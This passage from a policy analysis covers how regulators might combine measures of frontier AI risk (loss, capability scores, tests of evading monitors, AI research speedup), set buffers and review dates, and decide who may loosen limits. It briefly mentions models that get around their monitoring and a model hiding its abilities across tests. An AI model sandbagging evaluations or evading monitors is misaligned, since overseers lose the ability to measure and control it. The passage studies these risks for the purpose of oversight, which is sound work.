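Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three other measures: a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can get around the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

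How to combine the measures matters as much as which ones to include. Suppose a developer uses three tests, and each misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10 percent of the time. If the tests fail independently, the two simplest rules give very different results:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Act if any test flags the model | 0.8% | 27% |
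| Act only if all three flag it | 49% | 0.1% |

A developer who wants to avoid the safeguards has to distort only one of the numbers under the second rule, but all three under the first. In the earlier example, a rule that applied to any model with a loss below 0.89 or an index score above 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. The first rule therefore suits responses that impose little burden, such as more testing. For a more burdensome response, officials could use the first rule to decide which models to examine individually.

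The real figures would be worse than 0.8 percent, because the tests would not fail independently. A model that hides its abilities on one test is likely to hide them on the others. Measuring compute and loss helps with this problem, since a model cannot change how many operations its training took. Officials should also avoid averaging the measures, because low scores on everything else could then mask a very high score on hacking.

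### Buffers

The early-warning calculation for the hacking test also works for loss, with time to prepare added. Loss falls as models improve, so the buffer goes on top:

warning level = start of danger + (yearly fall in loss × years needed to prepare) + measurement error

If danger starts at 0.70, the upper end of Pachocki's range, developers need six months to strengthen their safeguards, and the measurement could be off by 0.01, then the warning level is 0.70 + 0.078 + 0.01, or about 0.79. The lower end of the range gives a warning level of about 0.77. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, is already past both. Six months of preparation adds 0.078 at the recent rate of change but would have added only 0.011 at the rate before 2026, so most of the buffer is due to the recent acceleration.

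A limit at which developers stop needs a different kind of buffer, because later training keeps improving the models they already have. Suppose regulators set a cap on loss at a point they think is two years of normal progress away from danger. By Ivanov's estimate, models held at the cap would still reach the danger point in just under four years. Regulators should therefore treat a cap as a temporary delay and know beforehand what they want developers to finish in that time.

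### Review dates

A limit that will not match the danger for long needs regular review. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change definitions such as "frontier model". The department cannot change the threshold itself, so it stays at 10^26 operations unless legislators act.

Legislators could instead make the compute threshold fall by default. If training efficiency triples every year, a law could divide the threshold by three every January unless officials found that training had improved more slowly. The threshold would then stay at roughly the same level of ability. It would also cover more developers each year, because many more can afford 10^25 operations than 10^26. California's revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties, but a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large one's.

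Reviewing limits on a fixed date also lets officials look at the evidence without having to decide one company's case at the same time. A developer that asks for a looser limit usually does so when it has a model ready to release. If reviews happen every January, a model that is ready in November doesn't change the schedule. Officials should still be able to tighten a limit between reviews if something goes wrong.

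### Who may move the line

Pachocki did not name anyone to judge whether a developer had stayed within a limit or reached the milestone for moving past it. Larsen and colleagues support his proposal provided a reasonable third party decides. A judge is needed at least as much for the milestone as for the numerical limit, because whoever decides that a "successor" to today's monitoring works well enough in effect decides when the limit ends. Developers with a model waiting should not make that decision.

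Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But unlike bank supervisors, who have a government agency behind them, evaluators can only report what they find. The European Commission can already fine developers, and it can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. A regulator with those powers could also rule on disputes about loss limits or waiting periods if legislators gave it the authority.

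Risk is highest when a limit is loosened. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a cap on loss, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that they were not allowed to use fully. Ivanov's figures imply that a cap that halved progress for two years would leave a backlog of about 13 points on the capability index when it ended. That is nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o1, and developers might close it in a few months. Spies could also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer that had never accepted the cap.

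Larsen and colleagues would reduce the backlog by limiting research on pretraining methods as well. Regulators could also loosen the cap gradually, but each small step would be easy to defend by comparison with the last. To keep the steps from adding up unnoticed, regulators could fix the total loosening in advance and require new evidence of safety for each step.
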